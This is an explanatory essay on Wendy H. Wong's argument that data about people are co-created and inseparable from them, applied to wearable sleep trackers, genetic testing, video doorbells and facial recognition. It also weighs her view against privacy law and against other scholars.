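# Wendy H. Wong on Data from Bodies, Wearables and Daily Life

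## Who Wendy H. Wong is and how daily life becomes data

Wendy H. Wong is a political scientist at the Okanagan campus of the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Canada, who studies what digital data about people mean for human rights. Her best-known work is *We, the Data* (2023), written for general readers as well as scholars. In it, Wong argues that data about a person come from two parties: the person who does something and the company or government that decides to record it. She also argues that nobody can afterwards treat those data as separate from the person.

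Much of this data now comes from the body. Wearables (devices with sensors worn on the body, such as fitness trackers, smartwatches and rings) record pulse and movement day and night. Cameras record faces and gaits, and laboratories read genes. All of this can be called "bodily data", though Wong has no such category. She writes far more about doorbells, faces and social media than about wearables, so applying her argument to them mostly means extending it to a case she has barely discussed.

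### From human rights groups to data

Wong studied activism before she turned to data. She finished her doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 2008 with a dissertation on Amnesty International. Her first two books are about non-governmental organisations (NGOs). *Internal Affairs* is about how their internal structure affects human rights, and *The Authority Trap*, written with Sarah S. Stroup, is about the strategies that international NGOs choose. Wong's website also lists several studies from 2019 and 2020 on whether human rights agreements change people's health. One tested whether the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had reduced child mortality.

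She described the change of subject in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *We, the Data* (2023), an interview that shares the book's title. The institute, at the University of Toronto, studies technology and society, and Wong was a research lead there from 2020 to 2022. A former advisor had talked to her about what artificial intelligence was doing to human life. After a maternity leave, she had also begun to worry about how much personal information people share online, though she could not say what was wrong with it. Reading more about AI scared her, and she found that technologists often left out the social and political consequences altogether.

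An early result was a conference paper with Julian Posada and Nicholas Weller, *We Haven't Gone Paperless Yet* (Posada, Weller and Wong, 2021), which compared the spread of digital data with that of the printing press in Europe. The press first dispersed power by breaking the Church's hold on the written word, but power then became concentrated again among publishers, printers and states. The press also created new political actors. In Russia, printers formed a new occupational group and within about fifty years were leading the fight for a free press in the revolution of 1905. On this account, the internet has followed the same course. It gave ordinary people access to information and to one another, and then a few companies that were good at gathering data gained powers of surveillance once associated with states.

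The analogy with the printing press works well for power but less well for data. As Posada and colleagues note, the new technology, unlike the press, draws data directly from everyone who uses it. For a device worn on the wrist, that difference matters more than the resemblance, and the 2023 book addresses it.

*We, the Data* won the 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy, a $60,000 Canadian award for non-fiction (Quill and Quire, *Wendy H. Wong wins 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy*, 2024). By then Wong had left the University of Toronto, where she had held a Canada Research Chair, for UBC Okanagan, where she is Professor of Political Science and Principal's Research Chair. *Championing human rights in a world of artificial intelligence* (UBC Okanagan News, 2024) gives the chair's subject as datafication. Her recent talks and newspaper columns deal mostly with large technology companies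 as a kind of government. In October 2026 she discussed how to regulate them on *Battle Rhythm*, a Canadian Defence and Security Network podcast that she co-hosts.

### What she means by datafication

Wong defines datafication as the recording, analysis and archiving of our everyday activities as digital data. A loyalty card scheme meets all three parts of this definition when it logs each coffee a customer buys, compares the purchase with those of other customers and keeps the result for years. A barista who only remembers a regular customer's order has not datafied it, because the definition requires a digital record.

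In the 2023 interview she described it slightly differently, as turning whatever people use a digital interface to work out into data. That definition is narrower and doesn't fit some of her own examples well. Someone filmed by a neighbour's video doorbell while walking to the bus isn't using an interface, and neither is someone sleeping with a tracker on. Posada and colleagues cover these cases better in the poster for their paper, where they write that collectors gather data both actively and passively, often without the person's awareness.

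Wong dates the explosion of data to around the mid-2000s. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that twenty years ago people did not have smartphones, and Google had not begun to track what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, meaning data about users beyond what a company needs to run its service. Wong gives no figures to support this approximate date, and banks, insurers and shops kept digital files on their customers long before it. Her reasons are more convincing than the date, because a phone goes where its owner goes, and a search company that keeps every query has an hour-by-hour record of what people wanted to know. Wrist devices that read the pulse reached a mass market later, around 2015, when data collection from other parts of daily life was already well under way.

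### Sources, collectors, subjects and stakeholders

Wong distinguishes between data sources and data collectors. The source is the person whose actions or body are recorded, and the collector is the company, government or other organisation that decides to record them and holds the result. These roles are clear with a fitness tracker, whose wearer is both the source and the customer. They are less clear with the video doorbell, the example that opens her book. The householder buys it and can save the footage, the manufacturer runs the servers, and most of the people filmed are passers-by who neither bought the doorbell nor agreed to be filmed. Wong illustrates this with an invented family, the Madeups. The mother counts fifty such doorbells on a ten-minute walk to the grocery store and realises that each is watching her.

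The usual legal term for the person whom data describe is "data subject". Wong dislikes it for two reasons. Political scientists use "subject" for someone who lives under a ruler and, unlike a citizen, has no say in making the laws, so the word suggests that people can only submit to data collection. The term also implies that the person is only the topic of the data, although the data would not exist without that person's activity.

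Wong considers the term "data citizen" but rejects it because citizenship is a relation to a state, and she thinks states have let large technology companies lead datafication. People are not citizens of these companies, and few can afford to be shareholders in them. She instead uses "data stakeholder" for a person who is entitled to a say in how others collect and use data about them. This entitlement rests on human rights, which everyone has, so it does not depend on having bought a device or agreed to its terms.

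When Wong complains about the term "data subject", she passes over the enforceable rights that European data protection law gives data subjects, which companies build their products around. Fitbit, the fitness tracker maker that Google now owns, tells customers in its privacy policy that they can see, download, correct and delete much of the data it holds, and can withdraw their consent. But a person uses these rights one account at a time, and mostly after a company has decided what to record. Wong wants people to have a part in that decision, and she is frank about how hard this would be. One person's data are worth almost nothing to a collector, who will hardly notice if that person leaves, and organising billions of people takes time and money that somebody has to be willing to spend. Political scientists call this a collective action problem, and Wong knows it from years of studying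 how NGOs get started and make themselves heard.

### Four values from 1948

Wong appeals to human rights that are older than the technology. She goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, and to René Cassin, a French jurist on the committee that wrote it. Cassin compared the Declaration to the portico of a temple. The columns stand for groups of particular rights, and under them lie four foundation blocks: liberty, dignity, equality and brotherhood. Wong changes liberty to autonomy, to stress people's capacity to act, and brotherhood to community.

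Wong doubts that simple definitions can do justice to the four values, but she gives working ones:

- Autonomy is making choices freely and acting on them.
- Dignity is a person's worth, both as the person feels it and as others honour it in their treatment.
- Equality is treatment without discrimination and up to a certain baseline.
- Community is about sociality and membership.

The portico is one drafter's picture of the Declaration, and other readers could divide it differently. But the choice is not arbitrary, since Article 1 covers all four in declaring that people are born free and equal in dignity and should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood.

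In an interview with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Wong explained that she went back to foundations, rather than describing how data affect each of the dozens of existing rights, because those effects may change as AI advances and she wanted tools that would last longer. She also thinks that people give up too easily when the talk is only of privacy, since anyone who feels they have nothing to hide will answer "so what?". Her approach is vaguer, though, because it is much harder for a court to decide whether a company has respected community than whether it has broken a rule about consent. Wong adds that people have so far understood the four values through physical integrity, meaning what others may and may not do to a body, but that data about a body can travel and have effects without anyone touching it.

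### A night's sleep, from sensor to score

Wong says very little about wearables themselves. In the first chapter of *We, the Data*, she mentions devices that people wear on their wrists and lists heartbeats and sleeping habits alongside credit scores, video and social media history. The chapter titles on Penguin Random House's page for the book cover data rights, faces, death, Big Tech and data literacy, but not wearables. The 2021 paper has half a sentence on Fitbit devices, in which the three co-authors draw on other scholars to describe them as invasive at best and a form of surveillance and social conditioning at worst. In April 2025, Wong wrote a newspaper column partly about 23andMe, a consumer genetic testing company. The example that follows therefore applies her terms but is not her own.

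When someone wears a tracker to bed, small green lamps on its underside shine into the skin, and a sensor beside them measures how much of the light comes back. Because blood absorbs green light, the returning light dips each time a heartbeat pushes a little more blood through the wrist. The sensor produces a wavy line with one dip for every beat.

Software then finds the dips and times the intervals between them. If three intervals in a row last 1,040, 960 and 1,000 milliseconds, the average is 1,000 milliseconds. A minute has 60,000 milliseconds, so the heart rate is 60,000 ÷ 1,000, or 60 beats a minute. If the average interval later lengthens to 1,200 milliseconds, the rate has fallen to 50. This is still measurement, done by timing and division, but it can go wrong because a loose strap or a moving arm also changes the light, and the software has to pick out which dips are heartbeats.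 Fitbit words its privacy policy carefully, saying it collects data to "estimate" heart rate as well as sleep stages.

An ordinary wrist tracker has to infer the stages of sleep. Sleep laboratories distinguish light sleep, deep sleep and REM sleep (the stage of rapid eye movements and most vivid dreams) by measuring the brain's electrical activity, eye movements and muscle tension. The tracker records none of these, only the pulse, the small variations in the time between heartbeats, and movement. Engineers use nights whose stages a laboratory has already labelled to build a statistical model that assigns each short stretch of pulse and movement data to the likeliest stage. When the app shows forty minutes of deep sleep, that figure is an informed guess and may be wrong.

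The sleep score is even further removed from what the sensor measures. A formula combines the length of the night, the estimated stages and the restlessness into one number, say 82 out of 100. There is no true score to check this number against. People at the company chose the inputs and their weights, and another company could give the same night a 74. Posada and colleagues observe that private companies invent the categories of data they go on to collect, and the sleep score is a clear example.

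When the device syncs with the app, Fitbit states, the data recorded on it go to the company's servers. (This policy covers accounts that customers have not moved to Google, which has its own policy.) A maker can also upload the signals first and then compute the sleep stages and score on its own machines. Either way, the data are linked to a named person, since opening an account requires a name, an email address, a date of birth, a gender, a height and a weight. Fitbit adds that it may draw inferences about the customer's sleeping patterns in order to offer advice. The customer is asleep for most of this recording, analysis and archiving.

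Suppose the same person wakes at three in the morning and types "why do I keep waking up at night" into a search engine. No sensor is involved, but the search company can log the words, the time, the rough location and the link the person clicks. The words record what somebody typed, and the company could infer from them that this person sleeps badly, but that inference is weaker than it looks because the question may be about a husband or a child.

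Wong's concept covers both traces. In her recorded summary of *We, the Data* for the Next Big Idea Club, a book service, she says that data now cover the most granular activities, "from heartbeats to search terms". Data protection law does distinguish between the two, and Fitbit asks its European customers for explicit consent to process health data, for instance when they pair a device with an account. Wong seems to have reason to ignore this distinction, since a collector could learn of the insomnia from either trace. But her definition leaves out another difference, which is that the person chose to type the question, whereas the tracker recorded every heartbeat once the person had chosen to put it on.

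## Why Wong says data are co-created and inseparable from the person

Wong calls data such as sleep records "sticky", like gum on a shoe, because they are hard to get rid of once a company has them. She gave the Schwartz Reisman Institute four reasons for this. First, data are about mundane behaviour that people can't avoid, such as walking, taking the bus or using a search engine. Second, they are effectively permanent, because a company may delete some of them but nobody outside knows where the copies have gone. Third, they are linked, because collectors pool, sell and recombine them. Fourth, they are co-created by the person who does something and the party that records it, which Wong thinks may be the stickiest feature.

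How long data last and whether they are linked depend on what companies choose and what laws allow. A tracker company could delete each night's record the next morning, and a legislature could forbid the company from linking it to other data. Wong accepts this and writes that regulation can make data less sticky. But no law can change the fact that data are co-created, because a recording needs both something to record and somebody to record it.

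### Two women looking for an apartment

Wong's examples of data that stuck are two American women whose housing applications hit problems because of tenant-screening reports, the background checks that landlords buy. By Wong's account, Rafaela Aldaco, a single mother of two, had won a place in a housing programme, but when she came to collect her key, officials told her they had changed their minds. A report from the screening company RentGrow had shown a battery conviction from when she was eighteen. Wong writes that the courts had expunged this record but that it survived in other databases. Aldaco lost the apartment and later lost her lawsuit against RentGrow.

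The legal sources contradict part of this. In *Aldaco v. RentGrow, Inc* (2019), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the federal appeals court in Chicago recounted that Aldaco pleaded guilty in 1996 and received six months' supervision under a diversion scheme. The state court dismissed the charge after she served the sentence, but nobody expunged the record, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Seventh Circuit rules that conviction under the FCRA is defined by federal law* (2019). The Fair Credit Reporting Act stops screening companies from reporting most adverse items after seven years but lets them report convictions of any age. As Justia's *Aldaco v. RentGrow, Inc* (2019) explains, the dispute was over what "conviction" means, not over a stray copy of the record, and the judges held that a guilty plea like Aldaco's was enough. Expungement might have helped her. In *FCRA and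 Expungements*, Community Legal Services of Philadelphia argues that a screening company can breach the Act if it reports an expunged case when it should have known better.

So the permanence in Aldaco's story is more ordinary than Wong suggests. A plea from twenty years earlier still affected her because a statute let companies report it, and Congress could change that statute. This correction doesn't affect Wong's question about dignity, which is when people should be allowed to leave their past behind.

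In 2018, Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon when automated reports wrongly listed a string of offences under her name, including burglary and domestic assault in Minnesota and selling methamphetamine in Kentucky. She has a common name, and the software had mixed her up with five other women, one of whom was in jail at the time. Johnson managed to convince a landlord that the reports were wrong. Wong adds that not everyone gets a chance to explain such mistakes, and that race, class and occupation can make data stick more to some people than to others.

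This is a good example of linkage but an awkward one for co-creation, because Johnson had no part in creating the data that stood in the way of her getting a home.

### The argument in steps

Wong's reasoning about co-creation runs roughly as follows:

1. There are no data about a person unless that person does something.
2. There are no data unless somebody decides to record it.
3. So the person and the collector are both necessary to the data.
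4. So neither of them has a full claim on the data.

The opening premises are close to true by definition, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 also needs the principle that whoever is necessary to a thing's existence has some share in it. Wong's phrasing sometimes hides this gap. In her summary for the Next Big Idea Club, she calls the data source "half of the equation", but showing that something is necessary doesn't show how much it contributed. A crop needs both seed and rain, for example, but nobody can say how much of it is due to each. In the book, Wong more carefully describes people as "at least co-creators".

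Wong's wording sometimes leaves unclear how active a part the person plays in creating data. In November 2022 the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2022) quoted Wong as saying of data that "you don't actually create that data yourself". This agrees with the book if "yourself" means "on your own", and the context favours that reading, because the article is about companies turning a customer's face into a stream of data. On the other reading, the collector is the sole creator and the person is merely what the data are about, which is the implication Wong dislikes in the term "data subject". *Why data about people are so hard to govern* (Wong, Duncan and Lake, 2025), which came out after the book, uses similar wording when it calls data co-created and then describes individuals as "the object from which data are culled".

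Wong's view of how data arise seems more settled than her view of how much the person contributes. For bodily data, it is often accurate to describe the person as passive. People act when they buy a tracker and put it on, but not when their heart beats at four in the morning.

### Taking the sleep record apart

The wrist tracker's sleep record is a useful test of Wong's first premise, although she does not use this example herself. Without a wearer, the tracker on the bedside table measures light reflected off the wood. It may still produce a wavy line, but the line does not record anyone's pulse. The premise holds, provided that having a living body counts as doing something.

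Without the maker, the woman still sleeps and her heart still beats sixty times a minute, but in the morning there is no record of it. There are facts about her night but no data. If she types "woke at three" into a spreadsheet on her own laptop, she creates a digital record and is both its source and its collector, so she doesn't share the claim on it with anyone. Co-creation always involves these two roles, but one person can fill both, and Wong's conclusion applies only when somebody else does the recording.

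A wearer's data also depend on other people. The device could measure heart rate without them, but it could not assign sleep stages, because the model that does so relies on data from strangers who slept in a laboratory. If the maker also tunes its score against its other customers, the wearer's 82 out of 100 depends on them too. Yet no single stranger is necessary. Suppose the formula compares the wearer's deep sleep with the average for 10,000 customers, which is 60 minutes. If a customer who gets 100 minutes withdraws, the average falls by 0.004 minutes, or about a quarter of a second. This is why one person's data are worth so little, which, as Wong and colleagues point out, leaves individuals with hardly any bargaining power.

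An account with two creators therefore leaves out most of the people behind a sleep score. Wong partly addresses this. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that data are "also collective", so she resists calling them "your" data or "mine". Data on one individual would be little use to a company, which profits by sorting millions of people into groups and predicting what each group will do. People don't choose these groups and rarely know which ones they are in. Wong sees this as a political problem, because people can't organise around a group they don't know they belong to.

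### What "inseparable" means

In her book, Wong describes data and humans as "tethered" and says no one can conveniently separate them. This view combines at least three different claims.

One claim is that data about people cannot arise without people. The co-creation argument establishes this, but data that came from a person do not necessarily stay connected to that person. A footprint needs a foot to make it, yet the walker may be far away by the time someone photographs it.

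Wong also claims that data go on affecting the person they came from. Aldaco's plea still affected her twenty years later, but cases like hers show only that data can have lasting effects. A pulse reading averaged into a study of a million nights may never affect the sleeper again. Data can also affect people they didn't come from, as Johnson's case shows, since the data that harmed her came from other women's lives.

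Wong's moral claim is that collectors ought not to treat data about people as "mere objects" to sort, pool and analyse. She gets there by reversing her own metaphor, writing that if data are sticky to humans, then humans "ought also be sticky to data". This doesn't follow, because facts about how data arise and what they do can't by themselves show how anyone ought to treat them. Her account of human rights supplies the missing premise, that people have a worth that rules out using them only as a means to profit. The argument also needs the premise that organisations often deal with people through their data, as the landlords did, so that when they are careless with the data they are careless with the person. With both premises added, the argument is good wherever data feed into decisions about someone, though it has much less force for the averaged pulse reading.

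The tether still allows data to be used. Wong writes that preventing all sharing would be wrong, since social, economic and political systems depend on knowing some things about people.

### Owning, selling and deleting

If neither the sleeper nor the company has a full claim, both are wrong to speak of "my data". The conclusion about the company is the more disruptive one for a business that trades in data as an asset. The law has not settled the matter. *Data protection beyond data rights*, an article on collective ways of governing data, describes data about people as having an ambiguous legal status, as both a commodity and an object of rights claims.

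Wong told UBC Okanagan that she is not a fan of letting people sell their data, as some reformers propose, because it feels "like selling parts of yourself". She would rather have users pay for services, and thinks that if apps cost more, people might keep only those that truly benefit them.

This objection rests on the idea that data are part of the person, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company helped to make them. Co-creation doesn't support the objection, since two songwriters can sell a song that neither wrote alone. If people paid more for services, limits on collection would still be needed, because the makers of wearable trackers collect data even from people who have paid for the device. Wong wants collection to become more costly for companies, so the two proposals belong together, but more expensive apps would still be hardest on people with little money.

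Permanence and linkage limit what deletion can do. A company can erase the sleep record from its own servers but not the copies it has passed on. Wong thinks some harm has already been done by then. In *Does privacy exist anymore?*, an interview with The Creative Process, she argues that a company that violates autonomy and dignity by collecting too much data cannot repair this by making the data private afterwards. She therefore favours data minimisation, the rule that a collector gathers only the data it needs.

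### Do people need a claim, a wage or a right?

One objection to the co-creation argument is that causing something to exist does not give a person a claim on it. A burglar who leaves a footprint in a flower bed has no say over the plaster cast the police make of it, even though the cast would not exist without him. Wong is open to this objection when she tells The Creative Process that people are stakeholders because "data cannot be created without us". The argument in her book is less open to it because it rests on human rights. Only that argument covers Johnson, who created none of the data in her report but had good reason to want a say in it. In the book's version, co-creation counts against exclusive ownership by either side, but human rights are what entitle people to be heard.

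Advocates of data ownership could reply that they care less about metaphysics than about bargaining power. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Ownership or rights* (2020) reports on a panel where Brittany Kaiser, co-founder of the Own Your Data Foundation, compared data to a rental property, with an agreement beforehand, payment, and damages if the tenant abuses the agreement. Kaiser cited an estimate that one person's data is worth $17 a quarter to Facebook (about 19 cents a day), and said this is significant money for the two billion people who live on less than $2 a day. Another panellist, the policy analyst Daniel Mwesigwa, put the average revenue per user in Uganda at only $7. Elizabeth Renieris, then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called individual ownership a divide-and-conquer strategy, because people who each seek their own gain lose whatever power they would have together.

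One person's data is worth almost nothing, which supports Renieris's case against individuals selling their own data. It doesn't refute the idea of data as labour, which holds that people should be paid for producing data much as workers are paid for work. A single factory worker among thousands is also easy to replace, but factory workers raised their wages by bargaining together. To argue against a data union that did the same, Wong would have to rely on dignity, and her comparison with selling parts of oneself is open to dispute. Most people object to selling kidneys but not to working for wages, so she would need to show that selling a sleep record is more like selling a kidney.

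European law suggests that the question of ownership may not need an answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people rights to see and erase data without making them owners, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that these rights continue after a person has shared the data. The law also makes some allowance for who did the work of producing the data. People can in many cases take their data from one company to another, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) explains that this covers information a company has observed, such as a location history, but not information it has inferred, such as a profile. On that reading, a customer could take her pulse log with her but probably not her sleep stages or score.

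This tells against Wong's view that co-creation hinders the right to be forgotten. A person who wants a record erased needs an enforceable right against whoever holds it, whether or not that person is its sole author. Wong's stronger reply is about power. Wong and colleagues examined the GDPR, the privacy labels in Apple's App Store, and Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre, which is a collective effort. They expect public rules to fall short because the platforms will have the same advantage in politics that they have in the market, and they conclude that some form of collective governance is necessary. Someone could accept this political forecast without accepting that data are co-created.

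### Other routes to a collective view

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen had already reached a collective view of data without this argument. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that the law's central concern should be the relations that data set up among people and their effects on whole populations. Viljoen wants to move from individual data-subject rights towards democratic institutions that govern data.

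Viljoen's approach differs from Wong's in how it handles people who have never worn a tracker. Suppose an insurer learns from other people's sleep records that night-shift workers in a certain district sleep badly, and raises premiums for everyone who fits that description. A worker there who owns no device pays more despite having created no sleep data, alone or jointly. Viljoen's approach covers this harm directly, whereas Wong has to set co-creation aside and rely on her points about groups and human rights. Viljoen's starting point seems better for data used mainly for prediction, but it need not displace individual rights. MyData's *In this together* (2023) argues that individual and collective approaches are complementary and that setting them against each other makes allies look like opponents. Individual rights still matter for someone like Johnson, who needed one particular report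 corrected.

Michael Harvey, the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, ties data to the person more tightly than Wong does. In his *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit* (2026), delivered on 29 October, he said that personal information is not about us but "is us", and that control over it is control over an essential part of who we are. This is hard to take literally, because the crimes in Johnson's report were not Johnson, and a sleep score that another company would have calculated differently is not the sleeper. If it were literally true, a collector could hardly be a co-creator of the data, and individual control would be the natural remedy.

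Harvey's practical position is closer to Wong's than this language suggests. He calls consent a cornerstone of privacy law but says that it has been "warped beyond recognition", and he wants to protect people's "individual and collective capacity" to have agency over their data. Harvey, Kim and Boivin (2026), in *To build trust in the Information Age*, concede that people can no longer realistically have the kind of control they once had. They would keep consent at the centre of the law where it is feasible, and elsewhere rely on other legal grounds, backed by safeguards and strong regulators. They also welcome a right to demand deletion in Bill C-36, a proposed reform of Canada's federal privacy law. But they still write of "the owners of personal information", whereas on Wong's argument neither the person nor the company owns it.

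## What is at stake when bodies are recorded

"It's not about privacy, it's about autonomy and dignity," Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute. People who worry about trackers and cameras usually ask for their data to be kept private. A company can promise this even if nobody owns the data, but Wong thinks that promise would not address the main problem.

### What privacy can't repair

Wong told The Creative Process that adding privacy later can't repair excessive collection. Her claim depends on the collection itself being the harm. She doesn't give an example from wearables, but an employer might hand out sleep trackers and store every reading in an encrypted file that nobody ever opens. A worker who thought a manager might look would already have gone home early from parties to protect her score, and encrypting the data wouldn't undo that.

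The argument is weaker if the worker never learns about the recording and nobody uses it. The recording then doesn't affect her choices, so Wong has to rely on dignity and say that the employer wronged her by treating her as raw material. Some people will accept that, but others will want to know how she is worse off.

Many privacy scholars would reply that their idea of privacy has always covered more than secrecy. The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein argued in 1964 that privacy is an aspect of human dignity. Three years later, Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide for themselves when and how others learn about them, which is close to what Wong calls autonomy. Data minimisation, which Wong recommends, is already a rule of the GDPR, so European privacy law treats excessive collection as a wrong even when the data stay secret.

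This reply seems right about privacy as scholars and European regulators understand it. Wong's objection does hold against the narrower idea of privacy in company advertising, which is that outsiders won't see the data. Her four values also cover some things, mainly equality and community, that even a broad idea of privacy covers badly. For example, a company could keep every face scan secret and still run software that makes more mistakes with black faces than with white ones.

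### Seventeen privacy policies

In *On data's 'practical immortality'*, reviewer Jessica Poon lists the Fitbit among the subjects of *We, the Data*, but the evidence on how makers of wearables handle data comes from other researchers.

In *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies* (2025), Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues checked the privacy policies of 17 manufacturers against 24 criteria across seven dimensions: transparency, purposes of collection, data minimisation, user control, sharing with third parties, security and breach notification. Two reviewers independently rated each policy on each criterion, giving one point for low risk, two for some concerns and three for high risk, so totals could range from 24 to 72. Google had the lowest risk score, at 33, and Xiaomi the highest, at 60.

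Twelve of the 17 companies were rated low risk on giving customers access to their own data. But 13 were rated high risk on publishing reports about requests for that data from governments and others, and ten on notifying people of breaches. According to CyberInsider, a separate review of ten manufacturers by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that only Apple and Google published reports on such requests.

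The total scores need some caution. Each criterion has the same weight, so a company gains as much from not asking for government identification, a criterion that 16 of the 17 met, as from encrypting its customers' data. The review also assesses only what companies promise in their policies, which Doherty and colleagues call its main limitation. Google, which scored best, agreed in 2022 to pay $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 US states that it had kept tracking people who had switched off their location history.

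Another problem with the criteria, on Wong's argument, is that most of them concern what a company does with data it already has. Only a few, such as minimal collection, concern whether it needed the data in the first place, so a company could score well even if it recorded every heartbeat of every customer.

The effects on autonomy are clearer when someone other than the wearer wants the data. Wang (2025), in *The Quantified Body*, describes employers that tie health insurance discounts to wearable data. Joining is voluntary, but an employee who refuses can lose the discount every month. If the discount is $50, refusing costs her $600 a year. A cleaner may be unable to afford that, even if a senior manager would hardly notice it.

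The Living Library recounts two criminal cases that bear on dignity. In Connecticut in 2015, a man reported that a masked intruder had murdered his wife, and detectives charged him, partly on the strength of her Fitbit data. In Pennsylvania, a woman reported a sexual assault, and police charged her with false reporting, arguing that her Fitbit data suggested otherwise. It would be odd to ask detectives to ignore such evidence, and in Connecticut it may have served the woman who wore the device. But a tracker's readings are estimates that a loose strap can make inaccurate, and police need a good reason to trust them over a woman's account. Such cases may become more common, since EFF's text in beSpacific's *Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports* quotes the surveillance company Penlink calling wearables an "overlooked source" for law enforcement.

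The sensor itself raises a problem of equality. Doherty and colleagues cite studies in which some wearables measured heart rate less accurately on darker skin. Melanin absorbs green light, so less of it returns to the sensor. An insurer that based premiums on these heart rate readings would be charging some customers for the device's errors.

### Genes and relatives

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025 (Graboyes, 2025, *Bankruptcy, Privacy, 23andMe*). Nine days later, Wong's *The ills of Signal and 23andMe offer chilling lessons* appeared in the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper. In it, Wong called DNA some of "the most personal and unique information about us" and noted that the company had more than 15 million customers.

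Customers' data were among the most valuable things 23andMe could sell. According to an article on the Queen's Law website, the drug company GSK had paid $20 million to do research with data from customers who had opted in. In July 2025, TTAM Research Institute bought the business for $305 million. The institute is a non-profit organisation led by Anne Wojcicki, who co-founded 23andMe and ran it for years. It then took the name 23andMe Research Institute.

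Customers could delete their accounts, withdraw from future research and ask the company to destroy their stored saliva. They could not remove their data from completed studies. Under its privacy statement, the company and its laboratory would also keep some genetic information, along with date of birth and sex, to meet legal obligations. The bankruptcy court appointed an ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect customers' privacy. Customers could stay or leave but had no vote on the buyer, so they were closer to data subjects than to stakeholders in Wong's sense.

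Deleting a genetic record also leaves much of the same information in relatives' records. Full siblings share about half their DNA on average, so a brother's record still holds much of what his sister deleted. An earlier breach at 23andMe exposed customers through their relatives' accounts. *23andMe's Data Breach* (Burns, Promislow and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on 23andMe accounts, and that the breach affected nearly seven million customers. By the company's count, the attacker got into only about 14,000 accounts, but each one exposed around 500 people on average because 23andMe let customers see details of their genetic relatives.

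So a careful customer with a strong password could have her data exposed through a third cousin's weak one. Coast Reporter's *The 23andMe data breach reveals the vulnerabilities of our interconnected data*, an opinion article, argues that current protections are poorly suited to data that are linked to other people's in this way. Protections also differed between countries. Britain's regulator fined 23andMe £2.31 million after a joint investigation with Canada's, but Burns and colleagues note that Canadian federal law provided for no penalty.

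### The Madeups' doorbell

One household's choice to use a video doorbell affects strangers. The Madeups, a family Wong invented, take a series of steps that each seem reasonable on their own. They buy a Ring doorbell because their teenage twins want one. After neighbours complain about stolen parcels, the Madeups widen the camera's range to take in more of the street and share footage through Ring's Neighbors app.

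Claire, the mother, then notices that the cameras mostly film children, people visiting local shops and cafés, and people who have to walk or take public transport to work. This is a point about equality, because homeowners choose to record and many of the people they record have no other route. Claire's husband, Jason, asks what difference it makes if nobody is doing anything wrong, and whether the children's safety matters more. Wong seems more sympathetic to Claire, but the story doesn't establish how much safety the cameras provide, and Jason's argument depends on that.

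Appealing to community doesn't settle the disagreement between Claire and Jason either. Claire feels the street has become oppressive, while Jason admires the neighbours who post footage and follow up leads. Both are talking about belonging, which the app gives to the people behind the cameras.

Claire wants to stop the Madeups' doorbell camera from recording. Jack, one of the twins, objects that everyone else would have to do the same. Turning off one camera would make little difference. Someone who passes fifty cameras on a ten-minute walk passes one every 12 seconds on average, and without the Madeups' camera it would be one every 12.2 seconds.

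The householders don't fully control the footage either. According to Wong, Ring had partnered with at least 1,800 US law enforcement agencies, and police could use a portal to ask owners directly for video without a warrant. In 2021 the company made police post their requests publicly, but they could still take a warrant to Ring if an owner refused. European law gives passers-by more protection. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a man whose home camera also filmed the street could not rely on the exemption for purely household activities, so data protection law applied to him.

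### Faces in the shopping mall

A doorbell video shows that someone walked past, and facial recognition can add that person's name. The software finds the face, turns its features into a list of numbers and compares them with lists made from photographs of known people. If two lists are similar enough, it reports a match. Wong's 2021 article on the subject, which LLRX republished as *As U.S. Capitol investigators use facial recognition, it begs the question*, mentions an Apple home system that uses the owner's photos to announce which friend is at the door.

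Wong finds it strange to call a face private, since people show theirs to everyone they meet. Her book, *We, the Data*, instead treats facial recognition as a problem for all four values. A face is central to how people understand dignity, and facial recognition systems have been less fair to some races and genders. Companies and governments can also use these systems to limit what people feel free to do and to target particular groups. *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024) also doubts that privacy is the right tool here, and argues that privacy concepts become harder to apply consistently as the technology spreads.

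Her article's main example is Cadillac Fairview, a Canadian property company that hid cameras in the information directories of 12 shopping malls. The cameras captured five million images, and software estimated the shoppers' age and gender. The company deleted the images, but a third party kept the data the software had generated from them. When a member of parliament said that people have a right not to be photographed and tracked in public places, Wong replied that no such right exists. She wrote that since the photos were gone, the problem was consent and not a violation of privacy rights.

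That distinction is hard to maintain, because Canadian privacy law requires consent, and it was the privacy commissioner who criticized the company. The example better supports her later argument. Deleting the pictures didn't undo what the company had done, without asking, to the shoppers in five million images, even though deletion sounds like a privacy safeguard.

A reform may also protect one value and not another. Better software could reduce the wrongful arrests of black people that Wong points to. But McArthur reports in *Is someone watching you* that London's Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, and even with perfect accuracy, officers would still have been checking people in the street whom they had no reason to suspect. People who don't want to be followed can leave a phone at home, but they can't leave their face behind. Wong still admits to "a sense of justice"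 when investigators use the technology to find the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and asks what people give up for it.

### Do bodily data need special protection?

The GDPR has a special category for genetic data, health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may not process these unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of scientific research. Whether data falls into this category depends on how it is used as well as what it contains. For instance, a doorbell's video of a face does not count as biometric data in this category until someone runs software on it to identify the person.

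Wong is impatient with debates about whether biometrics are more essential than other data. In a passage that Poon quotes, she asks about the way people shake a mouse while thinking, their credit card use and their commutes. She calls the familiar sense of personal data "outdated". She writes that by 2016 researchers could identify a person using location data from as few as two apps.

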